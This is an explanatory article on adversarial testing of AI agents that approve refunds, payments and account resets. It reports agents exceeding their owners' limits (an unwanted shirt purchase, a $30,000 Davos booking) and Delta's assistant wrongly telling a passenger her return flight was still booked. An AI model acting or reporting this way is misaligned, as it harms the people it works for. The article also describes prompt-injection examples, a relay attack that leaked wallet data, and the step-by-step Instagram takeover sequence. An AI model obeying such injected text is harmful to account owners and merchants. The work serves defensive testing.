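# Red-teaming and adversarial testing of AI agents that authorise transactions or access

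## What an authorising agent does and how it can be wrong

An authorising agent is an AI agent that decides whether a payment, refund, credential reset or grant of access goes ahead. An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) connected to other software, so it can move money or change an account as well as answer questions. Since 2025, companies have given such agents work that refund and password help staff used to do. Fraudsters have begun to target these agents, and in 2026 they may have hacked roughly 20,000 Instagram accounts through an AI recovery tool, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

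Red-teaming an authorising agent means attacking it, with its operator's permission, to learn whether it will approve requests it should refuse. An attack can enter at several points, which are easiest to see by following a single decision from start to finish.

### One decision, from request to action

A hypothetical support agent at an online shop can refund up to $500 on an order and reset a customer's sign-in credentials. It has a written policy from the shop and can read the customer's messages and any documents the customer uploads, such as receipts, photographs of damaged goods or a scan of an identity card. Under the policy, a refund requires an order on the customer's own account and a reason the shop accepts, and it can go only to the card used to pay. A reset requires evidence that the person asking owns the account. Refunds above $500 go to a member of staff for a decision.

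A customer writes that a $180 coffee grinder arrived broken. The decision then runs like this:

1. Request. The customer asks for her money back in her own words. There is no form, so the model has to work out what she wants.
2. Evidence. Some of it concerns identity (is she signed in, and as whom?) and some concerns entitlement (is there such an order, and is the grinder broken?). The order record comes from the shop. The photograph comes from the customer, who could have found it online.
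3. Policy. The written rules reach the model as text, in the same input as the conversation.
4. Judgement. The model compares the request and the evidence with the policy, and the outcome is to approve, refuse, ask for more or pass the case to a person.
5. Tool call. This is a structured request from the model to outside software. Here it would carry the order number, the amount and the instruction to refund.
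6. Enforcement check. Ordinary software between the model and the action applies fixed rules and can block a tool call. The invented shop has one such rule, which blocks any refund above $500. Some systems have no check at all.
7. Action. The payment system sends $180 to the card.

The $500 limit holds whatever the customer writes, because the check only compares two numbers (though two refunds of $400 would both pass). The rule about broken goods holds only as far as the model applies it correctly, and most of the shop's policy depends on the model in the same way. Companies already sell this mixture of fixed checks and model judgement as a feature. In *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers to "blend deterministic and agentic experiences", where "deterministic" describes steps that run the same way every time.

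The model's account of an action can differ from the action itself, so the two are worth checking separately. In August 2026 a Delta passenger complained about the airline's AI Concierge, which she had asked to cancel her outbound flight and keep her flight home. According to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, Concierge replied that the return remained booked, while the refund record listed both flights and showed all 32,400 of her miles back in her account. Anyone who had checked only the conversation would have marked the case as handled correctly. This is one passenger's story on a travel blog, and the blog's explanation, that the full ticket was cancelled somewhere between the model and the ticketing system, is a guess.

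### Three roles

The support agent decides on requests from other people, and several companies now run or sell such agents. Meta (2026) launched an AI support assistant that can reset passwords, and began extending it to people who cannot log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with select cases in the United States and Canada. Salesforce (2025) announced that Air India was using its Agentforce product for "a class of refund issues", but did not specify whether an employee still approves each payment. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes an agent that can look up an order, process the refund and update the customer's record with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported that AWS added further capabilities to the same line a year later. The AWS items are product announcements,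 so they are good evidence of what a shop can buy but not of how many shops use it. An agent that decides whether an employee may open a restricted database would have the same role. In all these cases, the likely attacker is the person making the request.

A shopping or payment agent spends on its owner's behalf. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* described how Amazon's assistant Rufus can buy an item once its price falls to a level the customer has set. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. The person instructing such an agent is usually honest, and the danger comes from the web pages, sellers and invoices the agent encounters. Some businesses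 block these agents. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reported that United Airlines had blocked bookings by unauthorised outside agents, a month after JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts.

For a spending agent, "entitlement" means the limits of the task its owner set. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an owner who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, and the purchase goes through because the owner approved general access to the shop weeks earlier and the access token (data that a service accepts as proof of permission) is still valid. The retailer cannot see the instruction not to buy. CBS News recounted a real case in which a startup founder asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at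 Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford.

Other agents only advise a human approver. In the nearest commercial example, described in AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025), an AI agent recommends actions to a customer-service representative and calculates the refund amount. It also initiates the return, so it does more than advise. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, in which a human adviser decides to give a customer a discount code and types a prompt to issue it, a job that once took about 15 screens and 10 minutes.

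Strictly, an agent that only advises authorises nothing, because a person's decision releases the money. In practice, whether the agent is authorising depends on how often that person disagrees with it. A representative who accepts nearly every recommendation adds little protection, particularly if she reads the agent's summary and never opens the uploaded receipt. A shopping agent that can make purchases becomes an adviser when it pauses for confirmation. AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* describes a travel reporter's test of Google's Gemini agent, which found a $767 flight to Cancún and asked her whether to proceed before buying it, making her the approver for that last step.

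### Two errors, and who pays

An authorising agent is wrong when it approves a request that the policy forbids (a wrongful approval) or refuses one that the policy allows (a wrongful refusal).

If the support agent wrongly approves a refund, the shop loses up to $500. A wrongly approved reset instead harms the account's owner, who took no part in the conversation and may not know it happened. According to NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*, which discusses account takeovers in general, a hijacker can read private messages, steal personal information, and pose as the owner to swindle the owner's contacts. A dollar cap is therefore a poor measure of the damage a reset can do.

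When a spending agent makes a wrong purchase, it is often unclear who pays. US law typically limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised charges to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the card issuer bears the rest at first and may pass it to the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the customer authorised the purchase. Nobody has settled what counts as proof when software placed the order. American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent error. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi instead hold customers responsible for an agent's mistakes if they give it access to their accounts.

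British rules leave a similar gap. A victim can recover money by showing that he never consented to the payment or, since October 2024, that a fraudster deceived him into making it. Arzu Abbasova, in RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, argues that a payment by a deceived agent fits neither route well, because the owner gave the agent authority to pay and the fraudster deceived the agent, not the owner.

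A wrongful refusal first harms the honest customer, who goes without a refund or stays locked out. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. The blog presumed that Meta had brought in an AI assistant to spare legitimate users that wait. The company later loses staff time and business. Merchants may also turn away honest buyers who use an agent. Chargebacks911 expects fraud filters built around human behaviour to raise more false alarms as agents do more of the buying, though it sells software for payment disputes and so has an interest in the warning.

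Wrongful refusals are also harder to detect than wrongful approvals. A fraudulent refund eventually shows up in the accounts, but a customer who gives up and shops elsewhere leaves no entry. A company can always reduce wrongful approvals by making the agent refuse more requests, up to refusing all of them, but it may not notice the resulting increase in wrongful refusals.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

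The unwanted shirt, the Davos slot and the Delta ticket all happened without an attacker. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which conventional programs are not. In prompt injection, text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. For example, a stranger might tell the support agent that the security team has already confirmed his identity and that the next step is to send the reset link to a new address. In an indirect injection, the text is in material the agent reads, such as a receipt with instructions in white letters on a white background to refund in full and skip the remaining checks.

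Prompt injection is possible because developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, which the model processes as a single run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never treat the contents of the field as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), so it has no such separation between instructions and data to enforce. Training a model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes prompt injection harder, but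 David C thinks it may never be completely preventable.

David C's example of indirect injection is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. In Abbasova's example, a small business lets an agent settle routine invoices under £1,000, and the agent pays a fraudster who emails an invoice with new bank details in hidden text. David C uses "indirect" only for cases like these, where the attacker never interacts with the agent directly. The support agent doesn't fit this definition neatly, because the same customer types the messages and uploads the receipt. It is simpler to classify an injection by where its text sits, so that text in the receipt counts as indirect whoever sent it.

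An injected instruction is useful to an attacker because the agent can do things the attacker cannot. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights gets it to use its own rights on their behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, the systems architect Norm Hardy took the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in the system directory where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite it, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

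Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not mark which one it was using. He proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", which identify a file and carry the right to write to it, so the user can hand over only rights he already has. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable". He says nobody can repair the model itself in this way, so the protection has to come from fixed limits on what the system around it can do. If a system lacks such limits, he advises its designers to assume the worst outcome of giving an attacker direct access to the tools.

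He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The shop can largely follow this rule for refunds by restricting the refund tool to orders on the signed-in account, so that a customer who tricks the model cannot get refunds on anyone else's orders. The rule does not work for credential resets. The person asking cannot sign in, so there are no privileges to drop to, and the agent's job is to grant rights that the person does not yet hold. The reset tool is therefore more dangerous than the refund tool, even though using it moves no money.

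### Where red-teaming comes from

Armies practised red-teaming long before anyone applied it to software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to the war games of the Prussian military in the early nineteenth century, and then to the simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government during the Cold War. "Red" referred to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in those simulations. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing assumptions. Computer security specialists later adopted the term "red team" for teams that break into an organisation's systems at its request and report how they did it.

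*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines the general practice as testing a system's safety and security "by methodically probing it as an adversary would", and adds that what counts as AI red-teaming remains fuzzy. With chatbots it often means provoking the model into offensive or incorrect answers. With an authorising agent the aim is narrower. The red team runs attack tests, deliberately choosing inputs to make the agent approve what it should refuse. The team also needs to agree rules of engagement with the operator beforehand, covering which accounts and payment systems it may touch, because a successful attack on a live refund tool moves real money and a successful reset locks a real customer out.

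## Accuracy testing and attack testing

Before the shop gives the support agent its refund tool, it will want to know how often the agent decides correctly. An accuracy test measures this by running the agent on requests sampled from ordinary use, with nobody trying to cause an error. In an attack test, the red team instead looks for requests that the agent wrongly approves. Both tests can use the same agent, policy and judge of correct decisions, but they differ in who picks the requests. A high accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence that the agent will resist a fraudster.

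### How each test works

For an accuracy test, the shop might draw 10,000 conversations at random from its logs and have experienced staff decide, from the written policy, what should have happened in each. It then gives the agent the same requests and counts how many of its decisions match the staff's. The result is an average over the distribution of customer requests, so a common complaint about late delivery affects it far more than a rare one about a recalled kettle. Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals both lower the figure, so the errors of an agent with 99.9% accuracy could be all of one kind or a mix of both.

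An attack test starts from the set of inputs an attacker could send, regardless of how often honest customers send them. For the support agent, that includes any message or uploaded document, in any order, over as many conversations as the attacker can open. The tester searches this set for an input that gets the agent to approve something the policy forbids. The result is either an attack the shop can replay or a record of a failed search, which is stronger evidence of security the more skill and effort the tester put into it.

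Losses also add up differently. Over N ordinary requests, the shop can expect to lose

N × (average loss per request),

and better accuracy usually brings the average down. If an attacker finds an input that wins an amount L and uses it k times, the shop loses

k × L.

L depends on how much the tool can pay out and k on how long the attacker can keep going, so this product does not depend on accuracy.

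### From averages to chosen inputs

The case against relying on accuracy rests on three premises:

1. An accuracy figure is an average over the requests that customers ordinarily send.
2. An attacker chooses his requests, and can choose ones that honest customers almost never send.
3. An attacker who finds a request that works can repeat it or pass it on to other people.

If all three hold, one flaw can cause more loss than all the agent's ordinary errors combined, yet be triggered too rarely in ordinary use to affect its accuracy. Testers therefore can't use the accuracy figure to put an upper limit on the loss from attack.

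Suppose the support agent handles 100,000 ordinary requests and gets 99.9% of them right. Even if all 100 errors were wrongful refunds of the full $500, the shop would lose $50,000. Now suppose one wording always wins a $500 refund, perhaps a message formatted like a note from the shop's warehouse confirming that the goods came back. If people use it 1,000 times, the shop loses $500,000, ten times the most it could lose from the ordinary errors. Those uses could come from one fraudster with many accounts or from 1,000 customers who read the wording on a forum.

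The fraud would eventually lower the agent's accuracy to 98.9%, with 1,100 errors in 101,000 requests, but by then the money would be gone. The shop needed to find the weakness beforehand, and a random test sample would probably have missed it. Even if one of the 100,000 honest customers had happened to use the same wording as the attacks, a random sample of 10,000 of those requests would have had a one in ten chance of including hers. If honest customers use the wording once in a million requests, the chance drops to about 1%. For an even chance of catching it, they would have to use it about once in every 14,400 requests.

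Even a sample that included the wording would give little warning. At 99.9% accuracy, the tester expects about ten errors in 10,000 requests, and one more would change the figure by only a hundredth of a percentage point. That single error would not show that the wording works every time. The tester could find this out by resending each wrongly approved request with small changes to see whether the agent approves it again. This takes little effort and uses the results of an accuracy test to begin an attack test.

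Repetition matters more with software than with people. A fraudster who talks one employee into a refund has to start again with the next, and employees talk to each other. The support agent is the same model in every conversation, and unless the shop builds something to link conversations, the thousandth use of a trick looks like the first. Real models vary their answers, so a given wording might work only one time in four. The attacker would then need about 4,000 attempts to take the same $500,000, which would inconvenience him but hardly protect the shop.

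An attacker seeking a credential reset chooses which account to target as well as what to say. An accuracy test uses a sample of accounts, most of which are of little interest to a thief. Someone who finds a trick that works will use it on accounts with stored cards, valuable usernames or large followings, so the average harm from a mistaken reset in ordinary use is a poor guide to the harm from a targeted one.

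### The precedent from biometrics

Biometric testers faced this problem long before authorising agents existed. A fingerprint reader compares the finger on its sensor with a stored record of the owner's finger. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly declares a match. Testers measure this rate by having volunteers present their own fingers against other people's records. Specialists call these volunteers "zero-effort" impostors because they don't try to imitate the record's owner.

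The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), calls each of these attempts a non-mated comparison trial. When volunteers make the attempts in person, testers choose the other people's records at random. Ideally they don't tell the volunteer whose record it is, because people who know may behave differently at the sensor. Under the standard, intentional misuse corrupts the data, so staff must discourage it. The sampling plan must also keep a small group of "excessively frequent, but unrepresentative subjects" from dominating the results. A fraudster who sends one message 1,000 times fits that description. These rules are sensible for measuring an average, but they keep attackers out of the data.

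The standard's scope excludes error rates for people deliberately trying to subvert the system, and it lists security among the kinds of testing it does not consider. A separate document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers the testing of defences against presentation attacks, and those tests have their own error rates. Presentation attacks try to fool the sensor with an artefact such as a mask, a printed photo or a fake finger.

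An experiment shows how much the results of accuracy testing and attack testing can differ. In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) made fake fingers out of gelatine and tried them on 11 fingerprint devices with either optical sensors, which photograph the finger, or capacitive sensors, which sense it electrically. All 11 accepted the fakes, at what the paper calls "extremely high rates".

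*Importance of Open Discussion on Adversarial Analyses for Mobile Security Technologies* (Matsumoto, 2002), presented at a workshop in Seoul, describes a cheap way to copy a finger in gelatine. The researchers pressed a live finger into softened plastic for about ten minutes to make a mould. They mixed gelatine with boiling water, poured it in and put the mould in a refrigerator. The process took around 40 minutes and used a 350-yen pack of plastic and a 200-yen pack of gelatine sheets. Five people aged from their twenties to their forties took part. The researchers counted how many of 100 verification attempts each device accepted, for all four combinations of live and gelatine fingers at enrolment and verification. The combination that matters for impersonation is a live finger at enrolment and a gelatine copy at verification.

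They also made fake fingers without the owner's help. They photographed a fingerprint left on a surface through a digital microscope, cleaned up the image, printed it on transparent film and used the film to etch a mould into a circuit board. They tried this on only one person's prints, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

The gelatine fingers would still have worked if the devices had very low false match rates, because those rates measure how often a device accepts a random stranger's finger, not a copy of the owner's. Matsumoto's list of things an attacker might present includes a sleeping owner's finger, a severed fingertip and an artificial clone. It also includes the finger of an impostor who makes no effort, which is the only entry the false match rate covers.

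The devices are more than twenty years old, so their acceptance rates can't be applied to fingerprint readers on sale today. The distinction between the two measurements still holds, and it also applies to authorising agents, with one difference that favours the attacker. An attacker has to make a new gelatine finger for each victim, whereas a wording that persuades the support agent to reset one password may work on every account in the shop.

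### Whether more capable models resist attack

Accuracy and resistance to attack may improve together. A model that is better at interpreting a refund policy should also be better at detecting attempts to get around it. If so, accuracy would be a usable, if indirect, measure of security.

Some evidence points this way. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals and building work for customers from other agents representing restaurants and contractors. Businesses could plant manipulative text in their descriptions. The researchers wrote five kinds by hand:

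- false credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide
- invented reviews and popularity claims
- warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants
- a simple prompt injection posing as a system instruction
- a stronger injection posing as an emergency override, with claims that rivals were closed or under investigation

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did badly, and injections often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business.

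The same experiments also found a weakness unrelated to manipulative text. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o accepted the first offer every time. Sonnet 4.5 resisted the handwritten attacks best, but a dishonest seller could still steer it easily by replying first, which would work better than an injection. The handwritten attacks did not reveal this weakness because they measured only resistance to those attacks.

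Some of the same researchers then looked for attacks that people would be unlikely to write. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reduced the market to one buyer and one seller haggling over ten coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so both gained at any price in between, and the seller made a loss only by accepting less than $4. When GPT-5 played both sides in 1,000 ordinary rounds, neither made a loss.

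The researchers then had a model read about 2,500 Wikipedia articles and turn them into about 30,000 bargaining strategies. One buyer claimed that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" capped the price at $2 a bean. Another said that its payment algorithm had hit a mathematical limit and could not go above $3. Against buyers using such strategies, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss as the seller in 0.2% of rounds, GPT-5 (the GPT-5.1 version) in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The researchers say that forthcoming work finds a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4.

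This comes close to running an accuracy test and an attack test on the same agent. A thousand ordinary rounds produced no losses, whereas a rate of 0.5% would have produced about five. The gap between models supports the objection, since the small model was more than thirty times as likely as GPT-5 to lose money. But the 0.5% rate is an average over thousands of strategies, most of which failed. A real buyer would keep only the few that worked, and the average doesn't show how often those would work again.

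Agents that communicate with one another can be attacked in further ways. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, exchanged messages and money on behalf of human owners. In one attack, the testers sent one agent a message presented as a relay game, telling it to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group received the message and gave up their data, and the message then kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages passed through more than 100 agents, but the original report gives that figure for the number of agents on the platform and the number of calls to the models.

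Another attack on the platform exploited the victims' caution. The testers registered three agents with official-sounding names, and each contacted the victim separately about an invented audit, naming the other two as agents who could confirm it. A victim that tried to check the story would therefore be asking the attacker. One victim heard from all three within eight seconds and replied with the names of five real contacts and a summary of its conversation with each. Some agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". An agent that resets passwords would be vulnerable to the same trick if it accepted confirmation from other agents that a customer was genuine.

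Microsoft Research presents these attacks as case studies and gives no overall success rate, so they show what can happen on such a network but not how often. They also don't show that the most capable agents were as easy to attack as the others. In a large public competition to attack AI agents in 2025, there was little correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

Capable models may well be harder to attack, and the marketplace results suggest they are harder to fool with familiar tricks. A shop that wants to rely on this still has to run an attack test on its own agent, because the agent's accuracy on ordinary requests doesn't show which unfamiliar tricks would work.

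### Limits on what an attacker can send

Attackers control only some of the agent's inputs. An attacker using the support agent's chat window can type messages and upload files, but he cannot edit the shop's order records or raise the $500 limit. He also needs a paid order on each account before there is anything to refund. If the shop allowed one refund per account per month, 1,000 refunds in a month would require 1,000 accounts, each with a paid order. That rule could reduce the $500,000 loss to a few thousand dollars.

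This objection is correct, and a real bound on losses comes from limits on what the agent holds or can do. In the coffee market, the seller's ten beans were worth $40 to it, so no strategy could cost it more than $40, however easily it was fooled. Qwen3-4B sometimes lost nearly all of that. On Microsoft's platform, the relay message stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. Neither bound depends on accuracy. The shop could calculate its own bound without testing the model, by adding up what the refund tool would pay if the model approved everything.

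Tight limits can shut out honest customers, however. If the shop capped total refunds at $10,000 a day, an attacker could use up the allowance early in the morning, and the agent would then refuse legitimate refunds until midnight. Limits on the input are also easier to get around than limits on the payment. The capacitive sensors in 2002 usually rejected fake fingers made of silicone rubber, apparently because the material didn't suit them. An attacker only had to switch to gelatine, whose moisture content of 23% was close enough to a live finger's 16% to get through. A chat window accepts far more varied input than a fingerprint sensor, so an attacker has more to try.

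### When ordinary errors cost more

The $500,000 example also assumes that somebody finds the wording and uses it 1,000 times. Ordinary errors happen without an attacker, and in a large enough business they may cost more. If half of the agent's 100 errors per 100,000 requests are wrongful approvals averaging $80, they cost $4,000. At that rate, the losses would reach $500,000 after 12.5 million requests, which a big retailer might well handle. This estimate excludes the cost of wrongful refusals.

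The likelihood of an attack matters too. If there were only a one in a hundred chance that anyone would find the wording this year, the expected loss would be $5,000, about the same as the cost of ordinary errors. A shop with a small budget could then reasonably spend most of it on accuracy. But an accuracy test cannot estimate that chance. The best evidence comes from an attack test, which measures how long skilled people take to find a wording that works.

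The two losses also grow differently. Losses from ordinary errors rise in step with sales, so the shop can forecast them and put money aside. Losses from an attack can go from nothing to hundreds of dollars a minute when a trick reaches a busy forum on a Saturday night. For a company that could absorb a $500,000 loss over five years but not over one weekend, the main danger is how fast the money is lost, which a comparison of totals doesn't show.

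### The customer who exaggerates

Some requests are hard to assign to either accuracy testing or attack testing. For example, a customer whose coffee grinder arrives with a scratched lid writes in annoyance that it is "completely destroyed". The shop's policy allows no refund for a scratch, but the agent accepts her description and refunds her. She exaggerated to get her money back, but she wasn't trying to trick a machine and would have written the same to a person.

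The definitions classify a request by how the test chose it, regardless of the customer's motives. Ordinary customers exaggerate, so a random sample will contain some exaggeration, and her message counts as one wrongful approval in the accuracy test. A tester who writes fifty versions of the complaint to see which ones get a refund for a scratched lid is running an attack test, even if one version matches hers word for word. The agent made the same mistake in both cases, but only the tester's search would show whether people can cause it at will.

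Sorting conversations by motive would also be impractical. The shop's logs already contain some deliberate fraud, and nobody can reliably identify it by reading, since Huang and colleagues found that their most successful strategies "didn't look like attacks at all". Under the biometric standard, testers may remove data for misuse only if they have outside confirmation that the misuse took place. For the shop, that confirmation could come from a chargeback investigation or a returned parcel that doesn't contain the product. Conversations that merely look suspicious stay in the sample, because deleting any that the agent paid out on would make it look more accurate than it is.

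An honest exaggeration can also become an attack with the same wording. If the customer tells her friends that saying "completely destroyed" gets a refund for a scratch, and they start using the phrase on purpose, an ordinary error has become a repeatable exploit against the shop.

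## What is put under test and what counts as a successful attack

Before attacking the support agent, a tester must decide which part of the shop's set-up to attack and what outcome counts as success. If a fraudster persuades the model to request a $900 refund and the shop's $500 limit blocks the payment, the attack has succeeded against the model but failed against the whole set-up, because no money moved. An attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attacks tried) therefore means little until the tester says which result she counted.

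### Three objects of test

A tester can aim at the model alone, the enforcement check or the whole deployed system.

To test the model alone, the tester gives it the policy, a conversation and a list of tools, then records the tool calls it makes. The tools can be dummies that move no money. An attack succeeds when the model makes a call that the policy forbids.

A tester can test the enforcement check without conversing with the agent. She writes tool calls by hand, many of them forbidden, and submits them to see which get through. For the shop's refund limit, she might try $500.01, then $900 written as text instead of a number, then an amount in another currency. An attack succeeds if the check allows a forbidden call.

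The deployed system is everything between a customer and the money or the account. It includes the model, the checks, the payment and email systems, the staff who handle referred cases, and every page or app that can receive a request. An attack on this system succeeds when it causes an unpermitted action, meaning one that goes through even though the written policy forbids it.

It is tempting to work out the system's result from the other two. If the model makes a forbidden call in a share r of attacks, and the check lets through a share p of forbidden calls, the share of attacks that end in an unpermitted action should be

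r × p.

If r is 20% and p is 1%, the formula gives 0.2%, or one attack in 500. But it assumes that the calls used to measure p resemble the ones the model makes under attack. An engineer who tests the $500 limit only with single large refunds would find that p is zero and miss the pair of $400 refunds that gets past it. The formula also assumes that every call goes through the check. Neither component test covers this, because the model test leaves the check out and the check test sends calls straight to it. Biometric testers distinguish component error rates from full-system error rates for similar reasons.

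### The Instagram takeovers

Attackers took over Instagram accounts through High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool. The attacks began around 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* list 20,225 people as affected. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta treats that number as an upper bound because some people who used the tool may have been the accounts' real owners.

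Hackers posted videos of the method online. Krebs on Security and Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot*, described much the same sequence from them:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home. This avoided setting off Instagram's automated protections.
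2. He started a password reset for the owner's username and chose to chat with the AI support assistant.
3. He asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
5. He typed the code into the chat, and the assistant showed him a button to reset the password.
6. He chose a new password and took over the account.

The code in step 4 proved only that the attacker could read his own email, so he never needed access to the owner's mailbox. Most of this sequence is based on the hackers' own videos, but TechCrunch, which published Franceschi-Bicchierai's article, confirmed that the mailbox shown in one video had received the code.

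### Was the chatbot talked round?

Press reports presented the takeovers as the result of a chatbot being easily fooled. Krebs on Security wrote that hackers had tricked the assistant. It quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compared AI bots with human support staff whom a caller can talk into handing over an account.

Meta gave the state attorneys general a different explanation. In its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), the company wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in "a separate code path" that kept the system from properly checking whether the email address supplied by the requester matched the one on the account. Instead of rejecting the request, the system sent a password reset link to the stranger's address. The videos show a code rather than a link, but in both versions the message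 went to an address that nobody had matched to the account. A Meta spokesperson later repeated to Gizmodo that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

Meta had a reason to prefer this explanation. A bug in ordinary code has a definite fix, whereas nobody knows how to make a language model immune to persuasion, and the company had just begun to offer AI agents to other businesses. But the published conversation supports Meta on one point, because it contains almost no trickery. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reproduced one attacker's message, which began "Just link my new email address" and then gave the username and the address. An honest owner who had lost her old mailbox could have written the same words, so no model could tell the two apart from the text alone.

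Meta's letter does not establish whether the assistant had anything else to go on. If it could see the address on file, it could have noticed the mismatch, and Goldin's comparison with a careless employee is fair. If it only passed the new address to another program that was supposed to compare the two, it made no mistake that its designers had asked it to avoid. In either case, "functioned as intended" is an awkward defence, because it implies that Meta meant the assistant to act on an address from an unidentified person and relied on a comparison elsewhere to catch impostors.

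### What each test would have caught

A test of the model alone would have shown the assistant asking for reset links to be sent to unfamiliar addresses, probably every time. Whether the tester recorded these as failures would have depended on her test plan. If the plan said the assistant's job was to forward the address, it should have passed. A dummy reset tool could have made the result look even better. If it rejected mismatched addresses, as the real one was supposed to, no test conversation would have ended with a stranger getting a link. A stricter tester might have required the model itself to refuse unfamiliar addresses. Meta could then have trained it to be more suspicious without fixing the bug in the reset tool.

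A test of the enforcement check would have found the bug quickly, but only if it was run on the faulty code path. An engineer submits a reset call with an address that does not belong to the account and sees whether the software rejects it, which takes a few seconds and involves no AI. Meta located the fault in one code path, so the check may have worked on others, such as the ordinary form for forgotten passwords, and a test there would then have passed. The check therefore needs testing from every point at which a reset request can enter, and Instagram had several. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) quotes internal documents which record that after the takeovers Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and left "all other entrypoints" available.

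Testing the deployed system would have taken one conversation. The tester would have opened an Instagram account, contacted the assistant as a stranger from another computer, and asked it to send the reset to a second mailbox. The message would have arrived there, and the system would have failed the test. The engineers would still have needed the other two tests to find which component was at fault, but they would have known in April that there was a bug.

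When Meta launched the assistant in March, it wrote that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems" to guard against bias and ensure consistency and accuracy, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). A tester checking for accuracy could have recorded the bug as a success, because the faulty path let in honest owners who had lost their old mailbox and supplied a new address. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its support agents had raised the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. That figure measures how often rightful owners get in, so a looser check would improve it.

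The deployed system also includes routes that ordinary customers never see. Meta wrote in its letter that it disabled the tool and removed the faulty path on the day it found the problem. A few days later, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed claims from anonymous users of a Telegram channel that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button, and that scripts could still reach the assistant through its API (the interface that programs use to access a service). Meta had said the issue was resolved. To check these claims, a tester would have had to send requests through the API, because the button was gone from the app.

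### Which event to count

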